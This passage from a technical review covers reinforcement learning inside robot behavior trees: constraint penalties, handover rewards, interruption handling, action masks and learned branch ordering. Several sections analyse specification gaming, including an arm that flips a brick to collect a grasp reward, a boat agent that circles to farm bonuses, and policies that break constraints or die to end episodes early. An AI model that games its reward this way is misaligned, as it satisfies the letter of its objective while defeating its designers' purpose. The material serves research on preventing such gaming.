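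The list doesn't include everything the character has achieved so far. The character needed materials and a crafting table to make the sword, but once it has the sword, it can lose the materials and the table without harming the task.

Kartašev and colleagues turn this into a reward for each time step:

- 1,000 if the postcondition is true;
- a penalty if an active constraint condition is false;
- −0.1 otherwise, so that the policy doesn't waste time.

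An episode ends when the postcondition becomes true, the character dies or time runs out. Kartašev and colleagues also tried ending it at the first violation, since the finished tree would interrupt the action at that point. The rest of the tree then dealt with the fire or the hostile creature, and the next episode began without a game reset, so the policy practiced in the kinds of situations it would meet later.

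### The Minecraft experiment

They trained *Chase cow* and *Defeat hostile* for 2 million time steps each, in four ways, and ran the complete tree for 1,000 episodes in each of two scenarios. The character started either close to a hostile and not hungry, or hungry with no immediate danger.

| Training | Near hostile: episodes with a violation | Near hostile: mean steps | Hungry: episodes with a violation | Hungry: mean steps |
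|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition only | 20.8% | 446 | 100% | 952 |
| Penalty of 10 per step | 5.6% | 422 | 18.6% | 303 |
| Violation ends episode | 3.4% | 437 | 1.1% | 184 |
| Penalty of 1,000, and violation ends episode | 2.9% | 460 | 0.0% | 176 |

In the hungry scenario, the character trained only on postconditions broke a constraint in every episode and took more than five times as long as the one trained with both measures. It spent 790 of its 952 steps in violation.

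It isn't entirely clear which constraint this was. Under the results for both scenarios, Kartašev and colleagues name *Safe from fire*, but in the text they attribute the delay to *Safe from hostiles*, saying the character ran too close to a hostile and had to fight it. The text is probably right, because a character can step out of a fire in a moment, and in the other scenario violations took up only 2.1 steps per episode on average.

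This also explains why the completion time near a hostile barely changed. The constraint there really was the fire, and breaking it added almost no time. The training that prevented the most violations produced the slowest character, by a small margin. For a warehouse robot, violations may matter far more than time. A fall from 20.8% to 2.9% would then be a large improvement but no guarantee. Even zero violations in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%.

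The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit in the last row comes from combining the two measures, because the penalty there is also a hundred times larger. A penalty of 10 per step is weak next to a reward of 1,000. A shortcut that breaks a constraint for five steps loses 50 in reward, but it still increases the expected return if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Kartašev and colleagues warn that a much larger penalty on every step could make training unstable. If the episode ends at the first violation, the policy receives the penalty only once.

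### Damage that the constraints miss

Active constraint conditions protect only what the tree checks before it reaches the action. For *Defeat hostile*, the only such condition is *Safe from fire*. If the policy wins fights by wearing out the sword, it loses no reward, even though the character then has to make a new one before it can eat. *Escape fire* comes first in the tree, so it has no constraints.

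The reward also has a small loophole at the end of an episode, because the rule for success comes before the rule for violations. A policy that reaches the cow and comes too close to a hostile on the same step receives the full 1,000.

The conditions may not cover every kind of damage. A warehouse robot may crush the item or scrape along the shelves while every check returns Success. An engineer can add penalties for such damage, but only if they anticipate it. A penalty also only discourages violations during training. Rietz and colleagues instead learn which commands are likely to break a constraint and keep the policy from choosing them.

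### Meeting the condition without its purpose

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. To help it learn, they gave a reward of 0.25 for grasping, which they detected by checking that the brick was at least 3 centimeters above the table. They assumed the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But they had measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm learned to get the reward by flipping the brick over.

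DeepMind (2020) described the reward in this case as the height of the brick's bottom face. Krakovna, in *Specification gaming*, later clarified that the arm got a fixed reward once that face was above 3 centimeters. A postcondition works the same way. It is either true or false, so the policy gains nothing by making it true in a better way. Stacking the brick upside down would have taken more effort and earned the same reward.

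The obvious remedy is a more complete postcondition. Krakovna suggests requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Each added requirement closes one loophole, but there is no general way to tell whether any remain.

Popov and colleagues ran into two related problems. Sometimes the arm met the condition for grasping but held the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. At other times it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the reward for grasping before it got the one for stacking. Kartašev and colleagues' reward avoids the second problem because the episode ends as soon as the postcondition is true, so the policy can't keep collecting reward.

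Popov and colleagues also found a way to train the arm without intermediate rewards. With a reward only for the finished stack, the arm learned nothing when every episode began with both bricks on the table, but it learned the whole task within a million time steps when episodes began at random points along successful runs. An engineer can do something similar with a behavior tree by starting each training episode for Place with the item already in the gripper. Place then needs no reward for grasping, so the policy has one less reward to exploit.

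### Breaking a constraint to get out

Kartašev and colleagues argue that ending an episode at a violation is always bad for the policy, because the policy can no longer earn the reward for success. This is true only if the policy was likely enough to succeed otherwise.

Suppose the violation ends the episode without a penalty, as in the third row of their results, and the policy faces 1,000 more steps at a cost of 0.1 each. If its chance of success is p, carrying on is worth

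1,000p − 0.1 × 1,000 = 1,000p − 100.

Stepping into the fire is worth 0. If p is below 10%, the policy scores higher by breaking the constraint. The tree then takes over and corrects the violation, but the policy's score no longer includes the time this takes.

Discounting increases the incentive to exit, because it shrinks a distant reward more than the step costs that come before it. With a discount factor of 0.99, exiting immediately yields a higher return than certain success more than about 460 steps away. Dying also ends the episode, and the definition has no penalty for it.

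There is no sign that this happened in Minecraft. The hungry character finished in 184 steps on average when violations ended the episode, so continuing was clearly better. The problem is more likely with a hard task, or early in training, when a policy rarely succeeds.

A penalty removes the incentive if it is larger than all the step costs the policy could still face. With a limit of 1,000 steps and no discounting, these total at most 100, so a penalty of 150 is enough. A much larger penalty can make the policy learn to do nothing. If an attempt succeeds 40% of the time and breaks a constraint 60% of the time, a penalty of 1,000 makes its expected value −200 before step costs, while standing still until time runs out gives a return of −100. With a penalty of 150, the same attempt has an expected value of 310 before step costs. But a 60% chance of a violation is hardly acceptable near a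 forklift, and there the engineer needs a guard or a shield whatever the reward is.

### Rewards from the return status

A tree's return status can also serve as the reward. In *Designing Behavior Trees from Goal-Oriented LTLf Formulas*, Neupane, Mercer and Goodrich (2023) convert a goal written in LTLf, a temporal logic for runs of finite length, into a behavior tree. An action in this tree returns Success only if its postcondition becomes true within a time limit. The authors outline a proof that every run for which the tree returns Success satisfies the original formula.

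They tested this in a grid of 16 squares, where a mouse has to fetch cheese and bring it home without entering a square with a fire. The mouse sometimes slips sideways instead of moving in the chosen direction.

They first computed policies from rewards set by hand, trying many combinations of values for the goal, the fire and each ordinary step. When the penalty for ordinary steps was large, the mouse often ended up in the fire, and its runs got shorter. As in the calculation above, if a step has a penalty of 1.5 and the fire has a penalty of 1, going into the fire loses less reward than taking one more step, provided that the fire ends the run. The tree correctly returned Failure each time, but this didn't affect the policies because they were computed from a separate reward.

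Neupane and colleagues then trained the mouse on the return status alone. The policy is a table with a probability for each move in each square. After a run of m steps, the algorithm adds

0.9^(m−t) × b

to the probability of the move made at step t, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The value of b is 1 if the tree returned Success and −1 if it returned Failure. The last move gets the full adjustment, and a move ten steps earlier gets about a third of it. The status of the cheese subtree marks where the first task ends, so the mouse can learn separate policies for finding the cheese and going home.

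After 200 training runs, these policies succeeded more often than those trained with badly chosen rewards. That is a fairly weak baseline, and a well-chosen reward might do just as well. But the method has no per-step penalty to tune, and a run that ends in the fire counts as a failure, so the policy gains nothing by ending a run early that way.

The return status doesn't fix a bad postcondition, though. If flipping the brick makes the condition true, the tree returns Success. The status also gives the policy very little information, since it shows only at the end of a task whether the policy has succeeded. A mouse on 16 squares can succeed by chance often enough to learn from this, but Popov and colleagues' arm couldn't, at least when it started with both bricks on the table.

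### Reward trees written by a language model

The masking reward behavior trees of Potteiger and colleagues give more frequent feedback, because the reward goes up or down whenever a subtask's condition changes. For each subtask, the tree checks whether the subtask is complete and whether the agent is near the right object. The tree also limits the policy's actions.

The subtractions prevent a common form of gaming. Krakovna describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race. In a reward tree, an agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing a door instead of leaving it open, as long as the subtraction is at least as large as the bonus.

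Potteiger and colleagues had a language model, ChatGPT-5, write the conditions and choose the allowed actions. They then used Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical statements, to check the conditions against a model of the environment:

- **Completion:** every run that completes the task must make the subtask's condition true at some point.
- **Proximity:** the agent must be near the object just before the condition becomes true.
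- **Persistence:** there must be runs that complete the task without making any subtask's condition false again.

These checks found mistakes. In a grid world with a locked room, ChatGPT-5 defined the first subtask as "the door is open". But an agent standing in the doorway hides the door, which then no longer counts as open, so the agent would have lost reward for walking through. Z3 found that the condition could not persist, and ChatGPT-5 changed it to "open or hidden".

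The checks cover only 25 time steps, though an episode can last up to 500. Persistence requires only that some suitable runs exist, so other runs may still lose reward for reasonable behavior. None of the three checks tests whether a condition captures its purpose. The condition that rewarded flipping the brick would probably pass the first two, because a normal stacking run also lifts the brick, and the gripper is right next to the brick when flipping it.

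In the locked-room task, the hardest of five, agents trained with the reward trees reached an average success rate of at least 80% with the complete method and at most 70% without the limits on actions. In a task where a gripper moves a block to one of two targets, agents succeeded more than 60% of the time with the reward trees, but almost never with a function that rewarded each subtask once and never took the reward back.

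Potteiger and colleagues also moved policies from a delivery task in the grid world to a realistic drone simulator, and tested each for 100 episodes. Among the policies trained in a version of the grid where the agent could drop its key at random, the one from the complete method succeeded in 94% of episodes. The one trained with the reward tree but without limits on actions succeeded in only 45%, less than the 57% for the one trained with a one-time reward. So in this case the limits on actions contributed more than the subtractions did. But the limits can also rule out a better solution, and in the task with two targets, agents without them sometimes did better.

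The trees have a weakness that backward chaining avoids. Their subtasks form a plain Sequence, for example opening the first door, picking up the key, unlocking the second door and reaching the goal. If the agent puts the key down after unlocking the door, it loses reward, and the tree sends it back for a key it no longer needs. Potteiger and colleagues mention this case as a problem for testing conditions with expert demonstrations, since an expert might always drop the key at that point. In a backward-chained tree, *Has key?* would come after *Door open?* under a Fallback, so the tree would stop checking for the key as soon as the door was open.

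## Interruption, back-and-forth switching and poor handovers between learned actions

An action can achieve its postcondition and still make a poor handover, leaving the robot in a state that the next policy can't handle, often because that policy never encountered such states in training. For example, if *Move to item* reaches the item at full speed, *Near item?* returns Success and the policy earns its reward, but *Grasp* takes over a robot that is about to hit the shelf.

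Two other problems occur when a tree switches between actions. Preemption can stop an action at a bad moment, for example while a walking robot has one foot in the air. The tree can also oscillate between two actions that undo each other, as when a robot keeps picking up and dropping an item. Engineers need to tell these problems apart, because a delay that reduces oscillation can make preemption dangerously slow.

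### Stopping an action halfway

In theory, an action stops as soon as it no longer gets a tick. On a real robot, the program that drives the motors often runs separately from the tree, so the designer has to make sure that it stops too. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021) describes two ways to do this. A synchronous action does a small piece of work on each tick, so the tree can stop it between pieces, but it progresses only as fast as the tree ticks. An asynchronous action runs on its own while later ticks check its status. It needs a halting routine that brings the robot to a stable state. For example, a two-legged robot puts both feet on the ground when the tree aborts *Walk*.

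A policy that outputs one command per tick is easy to stop, but the robot it controls may be harder to stop safely. If training episodes for *Walk* end only when the robot arrives, falls or runs out of time, the policy is not trained to stop in the middle of a step. The engineer then has to write or train a halting routine separately.

Halting an action also takes time. Colledanchise and Natale report that existing libraries make the tree wait until the halt routine has finished. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024) does the same and assumes that halting takes less than one tick period. At 20 ticks a second, a period is 50 milliseconds, which may be enough to stop a wheel motor but is hardly enough for a legged robot to put down a foot. The tree doesn't check any guards while it waits. A designer can avoid this by making a slow halt a separate action that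 returns Running until the robot is stable.

In *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025), an action returns Failure when the tree halts it. This is harmless if the tree only uses the status to choose what to do next, but if an engineer also uses it as a reward, the policy loses reward for interruptions it did not cause. Some interruptions are only pauses, such as when one arm has to wait for the other. *Improving the Parallel Execution of Behavior Trees* (2018) therefore uses separate routines for an action that has to wait and one that the tree no longer needs.

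The tick rate limits how quickly a tree can stop an action. *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* (2021) divides actions into quanta, short periods during which the tree can't interrupt the action. Each tick puts a token into a store that holds only one, and the controller needs a token to start each quantum and stops if there is none. The paper recommends quanta of about 100 milliseconds and a rate of 20 ticks a second, so that the controller doesn't run out of tokens while the tree is still ticking the action.

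The delay can be longer than one quantum. Suppose the controller takes a token, a tick replaces it a millisecond later, and then a forklift appears. The controller finishes its quantum, uses the stored token to run for another, and stops almost 200 milliseconds after the forklift appeared. A robot moving at 2 meters per second travels nearly 0.4 meters in that time, twice the allowance in the earlier example of the robot and the wall. Discarding the stored token as soon as the tree switches would cut the delay to about 100 milliseconds.

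### What a policy remembers after an interruption

The theorems about behavior trees assume that a controller's output depends only on the current state. A recurrent policy's output also depends on its memory, a set of numbers that it updates at every step, which helps it deal with things it can't currently observe. An interruption can leave this memory with values that rarely or never occurred in training.

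Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied interruptions with simulated drones. Their setup resembles a guard that takes over from a learned action and later gives control back, though they didn't use behavior trees. The drone must cross a 20-by-20-meter area with ten other aircraft. It can track only the three nearest, and it receives the direction to its destination on only 5 of every 45 steps. A policy without memory succeeded in about 10% of flights even with only three other aircraft.

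Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice with the same starting conditions and random seed, once with an interruption and once without. Interrupted drones collided more often after the policy regained control. The comparison excluded crashes within 1.5 seconds of the handback, so the extra collisions were not just emergencies that the other controller had passed on.

Part of the harm comes from the drone being in a different place. In a test that isolated the effect of memory, the memory from an interrupted flight was copied into the matching uninterrupted one, without changing the drone's position or what it observed. Collisions still rose by 4.6%. Long interruptions did more harm than several short ones. With a single interruption of 20 steps, the interrupted flight failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded in 48% of pairs. With four interruptions of five steps each, this happened in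 30% of pairs. Erasing the memory when the policy regained control made collisions more common, because it also erased information the policy still needed.

Conrad and colleagues trained all their recurrent policies with random interruptions. The share of episodes with an interruption rose from zero to one half over the first 2 million steps, which gave the policy time to learn to fly first. During an interruption, the policy keeps proposing commands that the drone doesn't carry out, so it should get neither credit nor blame for the result. The learning algorithm normally adjusts a command's probability by its advantage A, an estimate of how much better the command turned out than expected. Here it uses

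Ã = A if the drone carried out the policy's command, and Ã = 0 otherwise.

The memory continues to update during the interruption, and so does the part of the network that estimates future reward.

The ordinary recurrent policy was also trained with interruptions, but in about 15% of pairs it collided after the handback when the uninterrupted drone did not. Conrad and colleagues then gave the policy two more inputs: its own last proposed action and a flag that shows whether another controller overrode it. With three networks that first process these inputs separately from the sensor data, the rate fell to 4–6%. The best network had 74% fewer such collisions than the ordinary policy.

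The results were less consistent for the kind of interruption that a guard causes. In one test, another controller took over whenever an aircraft came within 2 meters. For two of the networks, the mission succeeded without interruption but failed with it in 24% and 29% of the flight pairs. For the third, this happened in about 47% of pairs, which was hardly better than the ordinary policy.

In a behavior tree, a preempted action normally gets no ticks, so its memory stops updating. When *Move to goal* resumes after a ten-second stop, its memory may still describe where the forklift was before the stop. A designer can keep updating the memory in the background, as Conrad and colleagues did, or leave it unchanged and give the policy the length of the gap as an input. In either case, the designer should train the policy with the same arrangement the finished robot will use.

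### Rewarding a good handover

In *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees*, Kartašev and Ögren (2023) trained a simulated ball to push a box into a goal area without leaving a flat platform. The tree has two actions. *Push* runs when the ball's distance to the box is below 2.5 times the box's side length, and *Move to box* runs when the ball is farther away. They wrote one deliberately imperfect version of *Push* by hand, which drives the ball straight to a point on the opposite side of the box from the goal and then straight at the box.

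*Move to box* received a reward of 1 for reaching the switching distance and a penalty of 0.001 for each step. It learned to arrive at high speed, which the hand-written *Push* couldn't handle. As training made *Move to box* better at its own task, the unchanged *Push* performed worse. Together, the two actions succeeded in only 39.59% of 10,000 episodes.

The reward explains why. Leaving discounting aside, a policy that arrives 50 steps earlier gains 0.05 in reward, and it receives no penalty if the push then fails. In the task as a whole, success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives −1, so a fall in the success rate from 97% to 40% lowers the average reward by 1.14.

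Kartašev and Ögren therefore replaced the fixed reward of 1 with γv(s′), where s′ is the state in which *Push* takes over and v is the value function of *Push*. A fast arrival then earns little if *Push* is likely to fail from there. With the same hand-written *Push*, the success rate rose to 96.69%:

| Reward for finishing *Move to box* | *Push* | Success rate | Mean steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
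| Fixed | Hand-written | 39.59% | 238 |
| Value of *Push* | Hand-written | 96.69% | 276 |
| Fixed | Learned | 95.20% | 248 |
| Value of *Push* | Learned | 99.86% | 204 |
| One policy for the whole task | None | 98.76% | 192 |

With the hand-written *Push*, the ball now took longer but usually succeeded. With a learned *Push*, which could already handle most arrivals, the new reward also made the whole task faster. The last row shows that this small task didn't need a tree. Kartašev and Ögren chose the task to demonstrate the method, which they intend for trees with many more actions.

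The new reward also has a mathematical justification. Let v₀ be the best achievable value for the whole task. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

v₀(s) = max over a of E[r + γv₀(s′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. When *Move to box* trains alone, its episode ends as the ball crosses the boundary, so the term γv₀(s′) is missing from that last step. The bonus γv(s′) puts it back if v is the same as v₀ on the other side of the boundary. The equation for *Move to box* then matches the one for the whole task. Since the equation has only one solution, the best policy for *Move to box* is also the best first part of the whole task.

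For v to equal v₀, switching must go one way. Kartašev and Ögren assume that every run of an optimal policy for the whole task goes directly from the first region to the second, stays there, and ends with a finite return. They extend the result to more actions by numbering the regions so that optimal runs only move to higher numbers, then training the actions in order from the last region back to the first. The tree can include hand-written actions, which the engineer leaves unchanged while estimating their values. The resulting policy is then the best possible with those actions.

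The assumption does not hold for many useful trees. If people sometimes take the item out of the warehouse robot's gripper, even an optimal run will return to *Grasp*. A surveying robot that has to recharge also returns to an earlier action on purpose. The value bonus may still help in these cases, but the proof no longer guarantees an optimal result.

The proof also requires the actions to share one overall reward, but Rietz and colleagues' warehouse policies each have their own subtask reward. Adding the value of *Grasp* to the reward for *Move* could therefore give the handover too much or too little weight. The value function is also a learned estimate, which may be wrong in states where the next policy has had little training. The previous policy could then learn to reach states whose values are overestimated.

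An action trained for one successor may suit another less well. In another of Kartašev and Ögren's examples, an agent leaves a room through one of two doors to reach object A. The nearer door leaves it 11 steps from A, and the other leaves it 2. If the agent is going to object B instead, the nearer door may be better. The designer can include the next destination in the policy's observations. If the destination isn't known in advance, but is A 30% of the time and B 70%, the bonus can use the weighted average 0.3v_A + 0.7v_B. The resulting policy is a compromise between the two destinations. Replacing one of the later actions may mean retraining the earlier one.

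### Learning which commands undo progress

In Rietz and colleagues' simpler test, a point moves across a plane to a goal, controlled by a behavior tree with a safety action and a goal action. Without constraints, the goal action moved the point up into the unsafe region below the goal, the safety action moved it back down, and the cycle repeated. To prevent this, Rietz and colleagues block commands that would take the state out of an action's convergence set, the set of states where the tree keeps the progress it has made.

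Checking only the next state isn't enough. A slope lies beside the unsafe region, and once the point is on the slope, commands have no effect and it slides into the region. The first step onto the slope breaks no condition but makes a violation inevitable.

The method therefore estimates whether the robot can stay in the convergence set from now on. Let l(x) be positive inside the set and negative outside. The feasibility of command u in state x is

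Q(x, u) = (1 − γ)l(x) + γ min[l(x), max Q(x′, u′)],

where x′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next command u′. The maximum assumes that the robot does its best from then on. The minimum keeps the worst value along the way, so a later success can't make up for a violation as it could in an ordinary sum of rewards. The discount factor γ ensures that repeated updates settle on a single answer. In each state, the policy may choose only commands with Q(x, u) ≥ 0. This restriction is called an action mask.

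For example, let l be 1 inside the set and −1 outside. If a command makes a violation inevitable k steps later, and not before, the equation gives

Q = 1 − 2γᵏ.

With γ = 0.99 and k = 3, Q is −0.94, so the mask blocks the step onto the slope. The discount limits how far ahead the method works. If the violation is 69 or more steps away, Q is above zero and the mask allows the command. A γ closer to 1 extends the range.

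In the test, the goal policy trained with the mask never entered the unsafe region, even during training. It learned in about 100,000 steps, compared with about a million for a policy that lost reward for violations. The data for the mask came from training the safety action, so the slides the estimator learned from must have happened during that training.

### Constraints in the warehouse

For the warehouse robot, Rietz and colleagues trained *Move*, *Grasp* and *Place* in that order. Before training each policy, they trained its feasibility estimator on the data collected so far. The first estimator needed data before any constrained policy existed, so they used 5 million transitions from an unconstrained policy, compared with the 100 million they used to train *Move* itself. *Move* appears in two leaves and its mask depends on which one is running. The mask stops the robot from releasing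 the item only on the way to the goal.

This order is the reverse of Kartašev and Ögren's. Feasibility estimators need data from the earlier actions and the value bonus needs a trained later action, so an engineer who wants both would probably have to train the actions in more than one pass.

Rietz and colleagues tested five versions in 1,000 episodes each. The last three columns show the share of episodes in which the robot violated each condition:

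| Training | Success | Timeout | Mean steps | *Have item* | *At goal* | *Safe from forklift* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 3% | 1,187 | 54.55% | 2.99% | 37.66% |
| No constraints, mask added afterwards | 44% | 31% | 2,782 | 0.20% | 1.30% | 34.37% |
| Penalty for violations | 83% | 1% | 1,155 | 13.77% | 0.10% | 43.46% |
| Penalty, mask added afterwards | 82% | 1% | 1,208 | 1.10% | 0.10% | 27.27% |
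| Mask used during training | 93% | 0% | 1,006 | 0% | 0% | 19.30% |

The unconstrained robot violated *Have item* 1,211 times, or about twice in each episode that had a violation. It switched back and forth between picking the item up and carrying it, and made little progress. Adding the mask after training nearly eliminated these violations, but the success rate fell from 78% to 44%. Rietz and colleagues explain that *Place* might have learned to finish by dropping the item from an unsafe height. The mask forbids this, and the policy hasn't learned another way to finish, so it runs out of time.

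The added mask may also have replaced one kind of oscillation with another. Fewer episodes had violations of *At goal*, but the total number of violations rose from 62 to 99, which is nearly eight per affected episode. The policy trained with penalties lost only one percentage point with a mask, presumably because it already avoided most of the commands the mask blocked.

The mask worked best when the policies trained with it. The robot then never dropped the item, and its success rate was 10 percentage points higher than with penalties alone. *Place* also learned faster, in about 13 million steps instead of 22 million, because the mask removed many commands it would otherwise have tried.

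### Why the forklift still comes too close

Even the best robot violated *Safe from forklift* in about a fifth of episodes. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because a forklift can break the theorem's premises by driving up to a stationary robot.

The way the estimator learns leaves another gap. Training minimizes the squared error of Q, which makes Q approach the average of the outcomes in the data. Suppose that after a certain command the forklift turns toward the robot 20% of the time and makes a violation inevitable, and otherwise stays out of the way. With values of 1 and −1 and γ close to 1, the estimate is about

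0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

The mask allows this command even though it leads to a violation one time in five. It would block the command only if the risk were above about 50%. Averaging matters much less for *Have item*, because switching off the suction almost always drops the item. This could help explain why the mask eliminated drops but not close encounters with the forklift.

A stricter mask that required Q to be at least 0.9 would block this command whenever the risk was above about 5%. But near an unpredictable forklift it might block every command, so the robot would need a default action such as braking. A worst-case shield would judge each command by its worst possible outcome instead of an average, but it would need a model of the forklift.

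### Delaying the switch

Some trees oscillate because a reading hovers around a threshold. In an example from *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020), a robot recharges when its battery is below 10% and otherwise works. Once it has charged a little, it goes back to work and soon has to charge again. A designer can add a variable, *recharging*, that stays true until the battery is full. But then knowing that the battery is at 50% isn't enough to predict what the robot will do, and the rule that resets the variable isn't in the tree. The paper recommends a small state machine above the tree that switches between charging and working, so that the memory is easy to see.

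Sprague and Ögren prove that a delay can be compatible with convergence. In the 2023 version of their design with a learned and a model-based controller, a condition called *Risk OK?* determines whether the learned controller runs or another controller first reduces the risk. They replace this condition with one that succeeds only if the risk has been acceptable for T seconds. The state now includes a timer that resets to zero whenever the risk is too high, so the tree still needs only the present state. With the delay, the risk-reducing controller runs in some states where the learned one previously ran, but the time limit on both still ends any loop between them.

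This delay applies only to the return to the learned controller, and the risk-reducing controller still takes over immediately. A minimum run time for the learned action would instead delay that takeover. If *Move to goal* had to run for at least two seconds once it started, a forklift at 3 meters per second could come 6 meters closer before the tree responded. A designer who sets minimum run times should let guards override them.

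Delays also don't stop actions from undoing each other's effects. With a two-second delay, the Minecraft character between the cow and the fire would switch actions less often, but it would still get nothing to eat.

A tree that never rechecks completed steps can't switch back and forth between them, but it also can't recover when an interruption undoes one. *Legs as Manipulator* (2023) tested this on a real four-legged robot that used its legs both to walk and to handle objects. The researchers built its tree from a single demonstration and interrupted the robot once during each task. A version without preconditions ran the learned skills in order and couldn't go back to repeat a step that the interruption had undone.

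## Letting reinforcement learning choose the branch

In the trees in the last few sections, the designer fixed the order of the branches. When a robot has several ways to do the same thing, that order is partly a guess. In *Simulation Results on Selector Adaptation in Behavior Trees*, Hannaford, Hu and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated walking robot three gaits for three kinds of terrain. Each gait succeeds on 80% of steps on one terrain and 10% on the other two. A fixed-order Fallback tries the gaits in the same order at every step, even on terrain where only the last one works well.

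Their adaptive Fallback counts how often each gait has run and how often it has succeeded. It divides the second number by the first, assumes 0.5 for a gait it hasn't tried, and sorts the gaits from the highest success rate to the lowest. The table shows the average number of ticks the robot needed to cross the same course:

| How the Fallback chooses | Mean ticks |
|---|---|
| Fixed order | 577 |
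| Sorted by overall success rate | 478 |
| Sorted by success rate on the current terrain | 358 |
| Only the top gait for the terrain, from the start | 490 |
| Only the top gait for the terrain, after 25 practice steps | 284 |

The last version is fastest because it retries the good gait after a failure, averaging 1.25 ticks per step. After a failure, a sorted Fallback tries the two bad gaits before returning to the good one, which raises the average to about 1.65. But without practice, the last version can get stuck on a bad gait. If the good gait fails on its first attempt, its estimate is 0. If a bad gait then succeeds once, the bad gait's estimate stays above 0, so the good gait never gets another tick.

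In a second task, the order expresses a preference. The robot has to reach a fire, and in the fixed order it walks first, using a high-cost jet pack only if it hasn't arrived within 120 ticks. It flew in 574 of 1,000 trials. Sorting by success rate made it fly in all 1,000, which slightly lowered the mean cost because it wasted fewer steps. When the limit was 150 ticks, walking always succeeded, but a version that also used sensor readings still flew first every time, at a mean cost of 376 instead of 245. By the stated rule, walking should have ranked first, and Hannaford and colleagues don't explain why it didn't.

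### Q-learning behavior trees

A success rate covers only the branch itself. Q-learning also takes into account what happens afterwards. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from choosing action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. (Rietz and colleagues' feasibility estimate, in the previous section, uses the same letter for a different quantity.) After each step, the algorithm updates

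Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α sets how quickly new experience replaces old.

Dey and Child (2013), in *QL-BT*, used this to revise a tree that a designer had already written:

1. Find the deepest Sequences in the tree and treat each one as a single action.
2. Run Q-learning on these actions in simulation. Dey and Child used a million iterations and chose a random action 30% of the time, so that the agent would try everything.
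3. For each action, list the states with a positive Q-value and keep the best half.
4. Replace the action's hand-written conditions with a lookup, which returns Success if the present state is on the action's list.
5. Working from the bottom of the tree upwards, sort the children of each node by their highest Q-value in any state.

No learning takes place after this, so the result is an ordinary tree that a designer can read and correct.

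They tested it with 100 prey and 20 predators in a simulated landscape with food and safe havens. These are averages over 100 trials:

| What controls the prey | Prey alive | Prey in a haven | Predators alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 84.4 | 27.4 | 20.0 |
| Highest Q-value, no tree | 79.1 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Revised tree | 86.5 | 47.0 | 19.0 |

Without a tree, the prey killed nearly all the predators, although the designers wanted passive animals. The rewards may explain this. Healthy prey could earn a reward only by attacking, and only prey with low health could earn the much larger rewards for eating and seeking safety, so getting hurt in a fight could lead to more reward.

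The revised tree did better than the original, but the experiment changed the conditions and the order together, so it can't show which change helped. Step 5 is also rather crude, because it ranks each branch by its highest value in any state. Suppose *Eat* is worth 50 in one state and 5 in another, where *Flee* is worth 20. If both lists include the second state, *Eat* comes first there too. The lists can also miss states. Some prey did nothing because their state was on no list, and Dey and Child had to add a last branch that makes them wander at random.

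### Nodes that keep learning

In *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*, Pereira and Engel put the learning inside the running tree. Their learning composite node chooses among its children, and the designer defines the node's observations and reward.

Pereira and Engel simulated a rescue agent that goes from room to room. In each room it should first save any victim, then put out any fire with the right extinguisher, then leave. In the first experiment, the tree fixed this order and the agent learned only which extinguisher to use. It used every behavior correctly 100% of the time. In the second, a learning node also chose among the three behaviors, and correct use fell to 97.4% for saving victims and 99.1% for the other two. Pereira and Engel attribute the difference to the trial and error that learning requires. The node had to distinguish only four situations,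 and the correct order was known in advance, so learning it brought no benefit.

Fu, Qin and Yin (2016), in *A Reinforcement Learning Behavior Tree Framework for Game AI*, tried a learning tree in a combat game, where their agent beat two of the game's standard bots. A year later, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Combining behavior trees with MAXQ learning to facilitate CGFs behavior modeling*, turned to simulated soldiers and vehicles for military training. Their learning method, MAXQ, comes from Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. A programmer divides the task into subtasks, each with a test for when it is over and a reward of its own. The value of choosing subtask a within a larger task i is then a sum,

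Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a),

where V is the expected reward during the subtask and C is the expected reward for completing the larger task afterwards. Several larger tasks can share the same V.

In the combination Iovino and colleagues describe, the designer writes a tree and marks the Fallbacks that learning should improve. Once the Q-values are known, new conditions let each child run where it is the best choice. Iovino and colleagues give no performance figures for this combination.

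Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a policy in which each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it, but the overall policy may still not be optimal. In the earlier example of a room with two doors, an agent that learns "leave the room" as a separate subtask takes the nearer door, even if the other one is closer to its destination.

### Is a behavior tree a special case of options?

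Pereira and Engel also wanted their nodes to inherit existing theory. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a course of action with three parts:

- a set of states in which it may start;
- a policy that it follows while it runs;
- an ending rule β(s), the probability that it ends on reaching state s.

For example, a robot may start docking with its charger wherever it can see the charger. The option ends when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger.

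Pereira and Engel prove that a behavior tree made of the usual nodes is a special case of options. In their proof, every node may start in any state. A Sequence or Fallback has a fixed policy of calling its children in order, and its definition determines when it ends. Leaves correspond to the simplest kind of option, a single command. They then define a learning composite node as an option that ends when its chosen child returns Success or Failure.

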